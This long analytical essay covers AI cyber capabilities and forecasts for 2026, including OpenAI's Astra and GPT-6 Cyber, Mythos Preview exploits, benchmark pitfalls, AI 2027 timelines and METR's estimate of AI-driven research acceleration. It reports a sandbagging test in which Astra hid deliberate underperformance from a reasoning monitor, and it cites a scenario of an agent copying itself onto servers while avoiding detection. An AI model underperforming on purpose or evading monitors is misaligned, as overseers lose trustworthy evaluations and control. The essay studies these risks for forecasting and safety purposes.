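OpenAI's definition requires exploits in "many" hardened systems but gives no number. OpenAI's experts reported two successes against hardened products, and Irregular recorded none in its strictest category. The published tests arguably don't meet a literal reading of that definition. OpenAI was still right to apply the rating, because a false alarm would cause some delay and annoy some customers, whereas failing to apply a warranted rating could leave a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. The individual results show more about what Astra can do than the rating does.

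OpenAI paused some training and monitored its own use of Astra. It also encrypted the model's files and required the model to pass alignment tests before wider use inside the company. OpenAI trained Astra to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. On a set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI searched for new jailbreaks, it still found some that produced help with exploits, and it added protections against them.

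OpenAI reserves Astra's advanced cyber abilities for vetted defenders, through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In a test of defensive work, the model completed 2.4% of requests for a proof-of-concept exploit under ordinary access and 92% under Daybreak Blue. The Critical rating therefore describes what the model can do, which is much more than an ordinary customer can get from it.

### GPT-6 Cyber

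OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra tuned for security work, to a small group of approved customers on 5 November 2026 and also rated it Critical. The company had already used a cyber model to search for flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes an automated process in which some agents look for flaws, others confirm them and judge whether an attacker could exploit them, and others write patches. One run cost $1.2 million and produced patches for 948 confirmed flaws.

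According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 Linux flaws and built working exploits for 948 of them, or 55%. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited 166. Both models used the same research tools, so the nearly sixfold difference is good evidence that the model itself improved.

All 948 flaws let someone who already has limited access to a computer gain full control of it. An attacker would still need a way in first, so these flaws would serve as the last step of an attack. They are also all in one system, so they add more to the evidence on depth than on "many" systems. Not all of them were new discoveries, as Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, reported that people were already discussing a third of them in public.

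The Firefox results measure an earlier stage, finding flaws rather than carrying out complete attacks on the browser. GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws that Mozilla classed as high severity, and supplied a reproducible test for each. Mozilla's classification is a useful outside check on how serious these flaws were. The model also showed that 30 known problems were worse than people had thought.

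### The UK AI Security Institute's measurements

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tracks the cyber skills of models across companies. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the institute estimated that the time horizon for cyber tasks was doubling roughly every eight months, which is almost threefold growth in a year. In 2026 it shortened the estimated doubling time to about 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth in a year.

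The institute also tests whether models can combine their skills in a long attack. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) describes a simulated company network that an attacker can take over in 32 steps. With a budget of 10 million tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes), GPT-4o from August 2024 completed an average of 1.7 steps, and Opus 4.6 from February 2026 completed 9.8. In April, the institute tested Mythos Preview with a larger budget, and the model completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts.

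That result is relevant to OpenAI's second condition, which concerns whole attacks. It does not establish whether the condition has been met, because the simulated network had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alerts.

A doubling time also depends heavily on what the tester counts. Cheng and colleagues measured how much money models could steal, in simulation, from smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. The total doubled every 0.7 months for recent Claude models, about seven times as fast as the institute's time horizon. But the test had only 12 contracts, and some held far more money than others, so a model could double its total by learning to break one more rich contract, without becoming twice as skilled.

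### How cyber tests mislead

A benchmark can no longer measure improvement once a model gets nearly everything right. OpenAI retired two of the tests it had used to identify High cyber capability because models had reached their ceiling, and Mythos Preview had largely reached the ceiling of Anthropic's internal tests. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench therefore gives only a lower bound on its capability.

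Recall from training data can also be mistaken for skill. In one ExploitBench task, OpenAI gave Astra a description of a flaw and the patch that fixed it. Astra failed to exploit that flaw, but it recalled a different one from its training data and used it to take control of the program. OpenAI warned that such recall might have inflated the score.

Both companies responded by testing models on zero-day vulnerabilities, which cannot have appeared as known flaws in the training data. This solves the memory problem, but nobody knows how many undiscovered flaws a program contains, so testers can count the flaws a model finds but not work out what share of the total they make up. The counts are also hard to compare across programs, since one program may have more flaws than another.

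It can even be unclear what counts as a success. In ExploitGym, a benchmark that academic researchers built with contributors from AI companies, each task is to exploit a particular flaw. Mythos Preview took control through the intended flaw in 157 of 898 tasks, or 226 counting attacks through other flaws. The lower figure better measures whether a model can exploit the flaw it was given, but the higher one matters more to an attacker, who only wants to get in.

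Differences in computing budget make comparisons between companies especially unreliable. In its corporate network test, the UK AI Security Institute found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview had two hours per task, with some standard defences switched off. OpenAI tested Astra on a revised set of 869 tasks and limited the amount of text instead of the time.

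GPT-6 Cyber later scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, while Mythos Preview's 157 successes amount to 17%. These scores are much weaker evidence of the difference between the two models than they appear to be. OpenAI's comparison of GPT-6 Cyber with its own GPT-5.6 Cyber, which scored 32.1%, is a safer guide to progress.

Most tests also leave out the people who defend real networks. Staff at a well-run company may notice an intruder and cut off access before the attack is complete. Irregular's shorter challenges give some idea of how much this matters. Astra's average success rate was 100% at finding and exploiting flaws and in simulated network attacks, but only 52% on evasion. A model that must stay hidden through a long attack would fail more often against alert defenders than its other scores suggest.

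These omissions tend to make models look more dangerous than they are, but a test can also make a model look safer than it is if the model deliberately does badly, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught it less than 11% of the time. The same monitor caught GPT-5.6 Sol nearly every time. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment is not evidence that it sandbagged its cyber tests. The result does mean that a low score from a model like Astra would be weaker evidence of safety than a low score from an older model.

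Deliberate underperformance cannot explain high scores, because a model cannot produce a working exploit by trying less hard. Some evidence also comes from outside the test environment, where OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's real systems in July 2026.

### The comparison with skilled people

Some security practitioners are less impressed by these discoveries than the AI companies are, because skilled people could have made them. Mozilla is well placed to judge because it fixed many of the flaws that Mythos Preview found in Firefox. In *The zero-days are numbered* (2026), it wrote that an elite human researcher could have found every flaw it had seen. On this view, AI has sped up familiar work without producing a new kind of attack.

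This is largely right about the flaws, with at least one partial exception. Mythos Preview built a highly reliable exploit for an ExploitBench flaw whose public exploits worked only some of the time. Seunghyun Lee, one of the benchmark's creators, said he had once discussed the same plan with an earlier exploit's author, and they had quickly dismissed it as too complex.

People also miss flaws that they are able to find. Mythos Preview discovered a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, a video program that researchers have tested extensively. Skilled people had years to find both, but too little time to examine every line of every program with equal care. AI greatly reduces the human effort this takes.

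*AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) puts the cost of OpenAI's Linux run at roughly $1,280 per flaw. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS* notes that skilled researchers have usually needed days to weeks to turn a known flaw into an exploit. At one week per flaw, all 948 would have taken one person about twenty years.

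Such costs are meaningful only if they include the failed runs. The search that found the OpenBSD flaw took a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000. The successful run cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. Even the full price is small for a criminal group or a government, and the search also produced several dozen other findings.

Speed matters most just after a company publishes a patch, because attackers can work backwards from the fix to find the flaw and target anyone who hasn't installed it. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview cut the time to build an exploit for a newly disclosed flaw from weeks to hours. It built eight complete exploit chains from 21 Windows kernel patches, without access to the source code, and these gave an ordinary user full control. Anthropic found that its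 public models could also build such exploits, though fewer, with their safeguards switched off.

AI also reduces the need for expertise. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to look for serious flaws overnight and found a complete, working exploit in the morning. This matters for OpenAI's threshold even if a human expert could have done the same, because the definition covers what a model can do without human intervention.

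Carlini and colleagues expect defenders, who can use the same models, to benefit more than attackers in the long run. In the meantime, finding flaws has become much faster than fixing them. When Anthropic published its results in April, software maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found.

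## What a cyber milestone says about the time remaining

When AI systems began to break into hardened software without human help in 2026, some people concluded that superintelligence was months or a few years away. That conclusion depends on three premises:

- AI became good at hacking through general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy.
- Those gains also help with AI research.
- The other skills that AI research requires will follow at a similar pace.

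If any of these is false, AI could master hacking long before it can improve itself. Even if all three are true, forecasters still have to get the number of years left from a dated scenario or from their earlier estimates.

### Whether hacking skill came from general progress

Carlini and colleagues write that they "did not explicitly train" Anthropic's Mythos Preview to hack, and that its hacking skills came from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. The same improvements made the model better at fixing flaws. Kokotajlo and colleagues had anticipated the hacking skills a year earlier in *AI 2027*, where the training that teaches an AI to write code and use the web also makes it a good hacker.

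The word "explicitly" leaves some room for doubt. A model that practises on a huge number of programming tasks will meet many crashes and memory errors, and outsiders cannot see how many of Anthropic's tasks resembled security work. The premise is weaker still for GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI tuned for security. Its scores show what a company can achieve when it trains a model specifically for hacking, so they are poorer evidence of progress in other areas.

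If general progress caused the jump in hacking, other abilities should have jumped too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports a "striking leap" on many benchmarks. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* looks at two indices that each combine many benchmarks into one capabilities score. On Anthropic's internal index, Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two months. On Epoch AI's index, outside estimates put it roughly on trend.

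The outside estimates converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's scale, so the apparent conflict between these results probably comes from using different trend lines. Because Anthropic had been behind on Epoch AI's index, a model could be well ahead of Anthropic's past trend but only level with the industry's.

The jump was clearer for hacking alone. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend across companies, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Mythos Preview was roughly on the industry's trend in general ability, so its hacking seems to have been about half a year ahead of its other skills. General progress therefore explains much, but perhaps not all, of the improvement in hacking.

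The cause of the jump also affects what to expect next. Todd thought it was most likely either a fluke, with Anthropic catching up on some benchmarks, or the result of an unusually large training run. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggested a model about five times larger. No company can make its models five times larger every two months, so a jump of that kind makes some future progress arrive early but doesn't speed up progress afterwards.

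*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* found Mythos Preview's jump in general capability more worrying than its hacking, because the jump might have been the start of a faster trend. A comment on the piece puts Mythos Preview 5.8 points above an Anthropic trend that rises 13.6 points a year, a lead of about five months. Opus 4.7, the next Claude model, came out soon afterwards and was only about one point above the same line, so it did not keep up the faster pace. We would expect this if Mythos Preview's lead came from its size rather than from faster research.

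### Whether the same skills help with AI research

Much of the work of finding a software flaw resembles AI engineering. Mythos Preview looked for flaws by reading unfamiliar code, making guesses and testing them, much as an engineer does to learn why a training run failed. Todd thinks long, independent coding work is especially important for starting a feedback loop in AI research, so he would watch Anthropic's index more closely than Epoch AI's, which he believes depends more on mathematics at the high end.

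But a model can be very useful for part of a job without speeding up the whole job much. Todd estimated that when Mythos Preview appeared, overall AI progress was only about 1.2 times as fast as it would have been without AI's help, partly because research also needs computing power for experiments. By that estimate, a model that could take over a web browser had only begun to speed up the work that might lead to superintelligence.

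### Skills that are easy or hard to check

The weakest of the three premises is that the remaining research skills will follow at a similar pace. An exploit works or fails as soon as the AI runs it, and memory errors are almost as easy to check, because a program called AddressSanitizer detects them as the software runs. When Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs that Opus 4.6 had found, all of them were real. A developer can use such checks to train a model on huge numbers of attempts without a person judging each one.

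An AI gets feedback on its research judgement much more slowly than on its exploits. Suppose it can write and test an exploit in ten minutes, while an experiment on a new training method takes a week. In that week, it could get clear results on about a thousand exploits but only one result on the training method.

Tests of whether a method works are also noisy. Suppose a new method raises a model's score by one point, but scores from identical training runs have a standard deviation of two points. To measure the gain with a standard error of half a point, a researcher needs about 32 runs with the new method and 32 with the old one. Even then, a method that helps a small model may fail on a large one.

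In *AI 2027*, a fictional company called OpenBrain has automated coding by March 2027 but keeps its human engineers, partly because research taste is hard to train with slow feedback and little data. A cybersecurity worker who replied to the essay *Today might be my last birthday* made a similar point about real models. The worker argued that searching for flaws suits them unusually well because it rewards broad knowledge and many attempts at a narrow problem with a checkable answer.

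One of Todd's readers raised a related doubt, that learning to finish tasks lasting several weeks does not make a junior programmer able to guide a very large project for years. Hacking a browser is difficult, but someone else has chosen the goal and everyone can recognise success, while a research leader has to decide which goals are worth a year of computing power.

Some recent evidence points the other way. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research, in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on tests of research taste. Lifland responded by raising his estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves. If the result holds up, AI's research taste lags its hacking ability by less than the argument about feedback suggests. However, P-Zero used tasks with verifiable answers, which leave out the decisions where slow feedback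 matters most.

### Reading the gap from a scenario

Some people estimate the time left by finding the milestone in a dated story and counting forward to the story's superintelligence. *AI 2027* is the obvious choice because it gives a month for almost every event. Its AIs become good hackers in late 2025, and superintelligence arrives in December 2027. The table matches three passages from the story with events of 2026, then adds the time between each passage and the story's superintelligence to the date of the real event.

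| Passage in *AI 2027* | Date in the story | Time to superintelligence in the story | Possible match in 2026 | Implied date of superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 is a good hacker | Late 2025 | About 24 months | Mythos Preview, April | April 2028 |
| Agent-2 could hack into AI servers, copy itself there and avoid detection | January 2027 | 11 months | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, July | June 2027 |
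| Agent-2 is a little worse than the best human hackers | February 2027 | 10 months | OpenAI rates Astra Critical, September | July 2027 |

None of the matches is exact. The agents that entered Hugging Face's systems, for example, were not setting up a secure base for copies of themselves. The estimate also depends heavily on which match is chosen. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) compared Mythos Preview with the passages on Agent-1 and Agent-2, and judged that it had not reached Agent-2's level. Someone who thought it had reached that level would add 11 months to April 2026 and get March 2027, more than a year before the date in the table's first row.

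The dates when AI actually reached these capabilities are uncertain too. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in building exploits, but less clearly in finding flaws. Serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 organisations in May 2026 were 262% above the 2025 level, but companies had also begun spending much more to find them. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked program that other AI tools had already searched. AI may therefore have reached part of the milestone before April, in which case a countdown from April starts too late.

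The AI Futures Project compares the whole story with reality, not just one passage. In February, its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the story's pace. The later update put the figure at 70% to 90%. The story reaches superintelligence 32 months after its publication in April 2025. At 70% to 90% of that pace, superintelligence would arrive 36 to 46 months after publication, between spring 2028 and early 2029.

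That is well after the mid-2027 dates in the table, because hacking has advanced further along the scenario's timeline than other developments. By September 2026, 17 months had passed since publication. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the world as a whole had covered about 13 of its months and reached roughly the scenario's May 2026. Astra's hacking was close to the scenario's February 2027, about nine months further on. Counting from the hacking passage assumes that everything else has come equally far, so the later range is the better reading of the scenario.

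Even if events matched the scenario perfectly, the match would not give a probability, because the scenario describes only one path. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought that progress during 2027 could be up to about five times faster or slower than in their story. If the same factor applies to the 11 months after Agent-2 learns to hack servers, that period could last from about two months to more than four and a half years.

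In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an AXRP podcast interview, Lifland explained that the team wanted to include as much detail as it could while keeping the story plausible. A story with many details is unlikely to be exactly right. If ten independent details each have an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 11%.

A writer cannot solve this by choosing the most likely event every month. Lifland gave the example of an extraordinary event with a 3% chance each month. A story written that way would never include the event, yet the chance of at least one over two years is about 52%. A scenario can therefore be realistic overall but a poor guide to when any particular event will happen.

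The gap after hacking also has less support than some others in *AI 2027*. The project formally calculates the time to superintelligence starting from a superhuman coder, not from a hacker. Lifland said the team made few changes after finishing its numerical forecasts because changing the story's dates would have taken so much work.

### Updating an earlier estimate

A forecaster can instead start with a probability and ask how much the new sign should change it. Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that a forecaster gives a 30% chance that AI will automate AI research within two years. Call the worlds where that happens "fast" and the others "slow". The forecaster thinks autonomous hacking would have appeared by now in 90% of fast worlds and 50% of slow ones.

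Out of 1,000 possible worlds, 300 are fast, and 270 of those contain the sign. The other 700 are slow, and 350 of those contain it. Once the sign has appeared, the forecaster can discard every world without it:

chance of a fast world = 270 / (270 + 350) ≈ 44%

Now suppose the sign would have appeared in 80% of slow worlds. Then 560 slow worlds contain it, and the result is 270 / (270 + 560), or about 33%. The sign is equally impressive in both cases and equally likely in fast worlds, but here the estimate barely moves because the sign usually appears in slow worlds too.

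| Chance of the sign in slow worlds | Chance of a fast world if the sign has appeared | Chance of a fast world if it has not |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 44% | 8% |
| 80% | 33% | 18% |

In both rows, the sign's absence would have changed the estimate more than its arrival did. This can happen when people expect a sign however much time is left, because seeing it then gives them little reason to revise their estimate.

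The argument about feedback suggests that the figure for slow worlds is high. Developers can train models on checkable tasks even if research taste turns out to be hard to train, so a world where AI research still depends on humans until 2040 could also have had excellent AI hackers in 2026. The date matters too, because a forecaster who didn't expect autonomous hacking until 2030 should react more strongly than one who expected it in 2027. Epoch AI's estimate of a seven-month lead over the trend suggests a fairly small surprise for anyone who had been following the benchmarks.

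Forecasters can also easily count the same news several times. In the first example, the sign is 1.8 times as likely in a fast world as in a slow one. A forecaster who applied that ratio separately to Mythos Preview, Astra and GPT-6 Cyber would raise the probability of a fast world from 30% to about 71%. But after Mythos Preview, a rival with similar skills was likely in both kinds of world, so Astra should have moved the estimate much less.

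In April 2026, FutureSearch made a modest update of this kind in response to Mythos Preview, moving its forecast for a superhuman coder from 2032 to 2031. The group had helped with *AI 2027*'s timeline forecasts but was more cautious than the scenario. It changed its forecast partly because of the model's hacking abilities and partly because conflicts between the US government and AI companies closely resembled the story. It still expected research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and government friction to slow progress.

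### Forecasters who give an interval

FutureSearch, Todd and the AI Futures Project all discuss Mythos Preview and give dates or intervals for later milestones, but none estimates how long after autonomous hacking those milestones would come. Todd comes closest. He thought existing trends would probably lead to "something like AGI" and an intelligence explosion in three to four years, and that an acceleration could shorten this to one or two. He thought the important question about Mythos Preview was whether it was the start of such an acceleration, but that it was too early to tell.

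*Today might be my last birthday* bases its estimate of the time left on AI's hacking ability. Its writer had for some years named AI's discovery of new vulnerabilities as a milestone. The writer expected that once AI could find and exploit flaws as well as the best human researchers, superintelligence capable of killing everyone would follow in "perhaps a few months; perhaps a few years". The essay says AI has reached this point and estimates that people have six months to three years left to persuade governments to stop the AI race.

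The writer's main reason is that AI at this level has little further to go before superintelligence. The writer adds that AI already does a significant and growing share of AI research. In reply to the cybersecurity worker, the writer accepts that skilled people could have found the flaws that Mythos Preview found, but argues that an AI as good as the best humans and much faster would be enough to take over the world.

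This last argument is a reason to expect danger sooner, but not superintelligence. An AI could do enormous damage with fast, expert hacking while remaining unable to design a better AI. The interval, when used to estimate when superintelligence will arrive, rests on a judgement about where hacking lies on a single curve of ability, and the essay gives no calculation to support it. The cybersecurity worker doubted that there was such a curve, because models that were brilliant at some tasks still made basic mistakes at others. The worker thought broadly superhuman AI was highly unlikely within two years.

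A cyber milestone is a better guide to how soon other companies will have the same capability than to how soon superintelligence will arrive. FutureSearch reports that Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tested Mythos Preview, expected competitors to develop similar abilities within six to eighteen months. OpenAI released Astra after five months.

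## Judging whether AI is speeding up AI research

Faster AI research would bring every later milestone closer, so evidence of it bears more directly on the time remaining than evidence about hacking does. Evidence of a speedup is also harder to get, because nobody can observe how fast the same company would have progressed in the same year without AI. Anyone judging this threshold has to estimate that speed.

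### What the thresholds require

Anthropic crosses its threshold if AI can fully replace its research staff, or if AI has sped up progress enough. The test for speed has two conditions, which Cotra sets out from the July 2026 version of the policy:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as they did at the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research.
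- The acceleration is plausibly attributable to AI automating that research, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

Because the threshold uses the word "expects", the company can cross it before any existing model has doubled its pace. "Plausibly" means that AI need only be a plausible cause of the doubling. The comparison is with the company's "fastest sustained" pace, which sets a higher bar than its usual pace. If a company's models usually gained 15 points a year on some index but gained 20 a year during their best long stretch, the threshold would be 40 points a year, not 30.

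OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels for AI self-improvement, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist. It also reaches Critical if it produces a generation of improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and OpenAI can sustain that pace for several months.

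Anthropic's doubling is therefore much easier to reach than OpenAI's fivefold pace. OpenAI's High level is a different kind of threshold, because it describes help to individual researchers. A company could give all its researchers an excellent assistant and still improve its models only slightly faster, if the researchers spent most of their time waiting for experiments to finish.

### From the August report to the November filing

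On 14 August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report covering February to July. The company wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary, noted that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less conviction because its models had saturated its best task-based tests.

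Anthropic was less sure in the private version of its report, which it gave to METR. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That seems right, because nobody can measure the pace of research to within 2%, so the public wording implied a clearer result than Anthropic had.

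On 5 November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

By then Anthropic was moving towards the same view. Earlier that week it had told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, published on 9 November, it said it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". A day later it amended its prospectus again to say that it had met the threshold. Zinner reports that Anthropic based this on its expectations and overall pace, not on what it had observed from current models.

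The last two statements are compatible, because the system card concerns a single model and the prospectus concerns the company's direction. Letting expectations count also makes sense, because nobody can distinguish a faster trend from one lucky release until several models have come out. A company that waited for proof would learn that its pace had doubled some months after it happened. Outsiders cannot examine an expectation, so the best independent check is METR's other November publication, which covers the company's pace as a whole.

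### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data. METR saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models.

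Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9 times |
| 95% interval for that analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
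| Range across other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

At 1.9 times the old pace, a year brings about 23 months of earlier progress. The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range, from 1.1 to 2.9, comes from choices that the data do not settle, such as the assumed difference in difficulty between the easy tasks and the hardest ones. A rise from 90% to 95% on a benchmark could be a small gain or a very large one, depending on how hard the last few tasks are. According to Brinsa, METR found that most of the alternative choices fitted the data about equally well. Benchmark saturation makes the problem worse.

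METR offered two explanations for the drop to 1.4. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, in which case part of the apparent acceleration comes from that error. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the lower figure a poor guide to Anthropic's own progress.

Adding unreleased models had a large effect on the result, raising the estimated pace from about 1.7 times, the figure in an earlier system card, to about 1.9. The unreleased models also rule out a single jump at Mythos Preview with no change in the trend. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that the public models alone could be read that way.

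dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a smaller acceleration, to 1.63 times the old slope, also fit the points quite well. On that reading, part of the 1.9-fold acceleration came from one unusually large model, and the sustained pace was below the threshold.

The estimated acceleration also depends on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas Anthropic's threshold refers to the fastest sustained rate. Anthropic may have had a slow stretch before late 2025, which would make the later rise look larger than it was. But AI was already helping somewhat in 2025, so a baseline without any AI would have been a little lower. There is good evidence of a substantial acceleration, but the public evidence cannot establish that it has reached a factor of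 two.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought that other factors probably played a large role in late 2025 and that AI became the main cause later. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

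If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old level. If AI caused half, the figure would be 1.5. Anthropic's threshold requires only that the doubling be plausibly attributable to AI and sets no minimum share, so either figure might satisfy it.

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that the true share is below half. Companies use computing power for experiments as well as for a model's final training. When AI makes researchers faster, they have more ideas to test, so the company has a strong incentive to give them more computing power. METR's finding about training compute does not rule this out. Tadepalli infers the extra computing power from Anthropic's incentives, since the company does not publish how much it uses for research.

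Part of this disagreement is about what to count. If Anthropic bought more computing power for experiments because AI had made its researchers faster, AI indirectly helped cause the extra progress, and it is reasonable to give it some of the credit. For predicting future progress, however, it matters more that a company needs chips to repeat the gain, since chips are harder to copy than software.

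METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that this might change soon. The acceleration METR measured came mostly from people working with AI, so it is evidence about a stage before the Automated Coder or the Superhuman AI Researcher.

### What the redactions hide

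Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's account, but METR kept the right to disclose removals and say whether its findings depended on the removed material. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Without it, readers cannot check whether Anthropic's algorithms have improved as quickly as a doubled overall pace would require, or see why METR chose 80% instead of 50%. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers cannot test that finding either.

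Mowshowitz infers from the redactions that the hidden case is stronger than the public one. METR did rely on more than AECI, but it wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. The private data probably include better evidence than the public data, but no decisive measurement.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who is responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That is a serious reason, particularly for anyone who fears a race, but the redactions also leave the public relying on one small team's judgement.

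METR disclosed several facts that help readers decide how far to trust that judgement. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

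Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, add that METR is funded by donations and does not accept payment for its work. METR also contradicted Anthropic's published conclusion about the July models. These are good reasons to give its estimate more weight than a company's own, though they don't make the estimate reproducible.

### From a doubled pace to a tenfold speed-up in labour

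Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by far more than a factor of two. Cotra reasons backward from the pace of progress to the labour needed to produce it.

The first step comes from the discussion of effective compute. If training compute grows no faster than before, doubling the overall pace of progress requires algorithmic progress to speed up by a factor of 2 plus the previous ratio of compute growth to algorithmic growth, or about 2.5 to 3. Cotra widens the range to 2 to 3 because the overall acceleration may be less than twofold and AI may not have caused all of it.

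Better algorithms, in turn, require both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra uses a simple economic model, called Cobb–Douglas, in which the two matter equally:

rate of algorithmic progress = √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute follows its previous trend, doubling the rate of algorithmic progress takes four times as much research labour and tripling it takes nine times as much, because the labour required grows with the square of the speed-up.

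The equal weights are an assumption. Tadepalli uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that gives labour slightly more weight, with an exponent of 0.55 instead of 0.5. This lowers the range to 3.5 to 7.4, which hardly changes the conclusion.

The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Before AI contributed much, Anthropic offset the growing difficulty and kept up a steady pace by hiring more people and buying more chips. At a faster pace, researchers use up the easy ideas sooner, while the company's human staff grows no faster than before. AI's contribution therefore has to keep increasing just to maintain the new pace.

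To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose that a year of progress at the old pace makes the next ideas twice as hard to find, and that algorithmic progress is now 2.5 times as fast. After three months, research is about 30% harder than it would have been at the old pace. To make up for that with labour alone, the company needs about 1.7 times as much (1.3 squared). The required uplift therefore rises from 6.25 to about 10.5 after three months, and would reach 50 after a full year.

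Cotra's own estimate for Anthropic is about 10, with wide uncertainty. As the example suggests, the figure depends heavily on how long AI has been driving the faster pace. METR thought other causes mattered more than AI in late 2025, which fits an estimate of 10 better than one of 50.

Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to a bubble in which every researcher lives through ten days for each day outside. Adding nine colleagues per researcher would not have the same effect. Large teams lose time to coordination, and ten people rarely finish one person's project in a tenth of the time, so hiring could probably never have produced such a gain.

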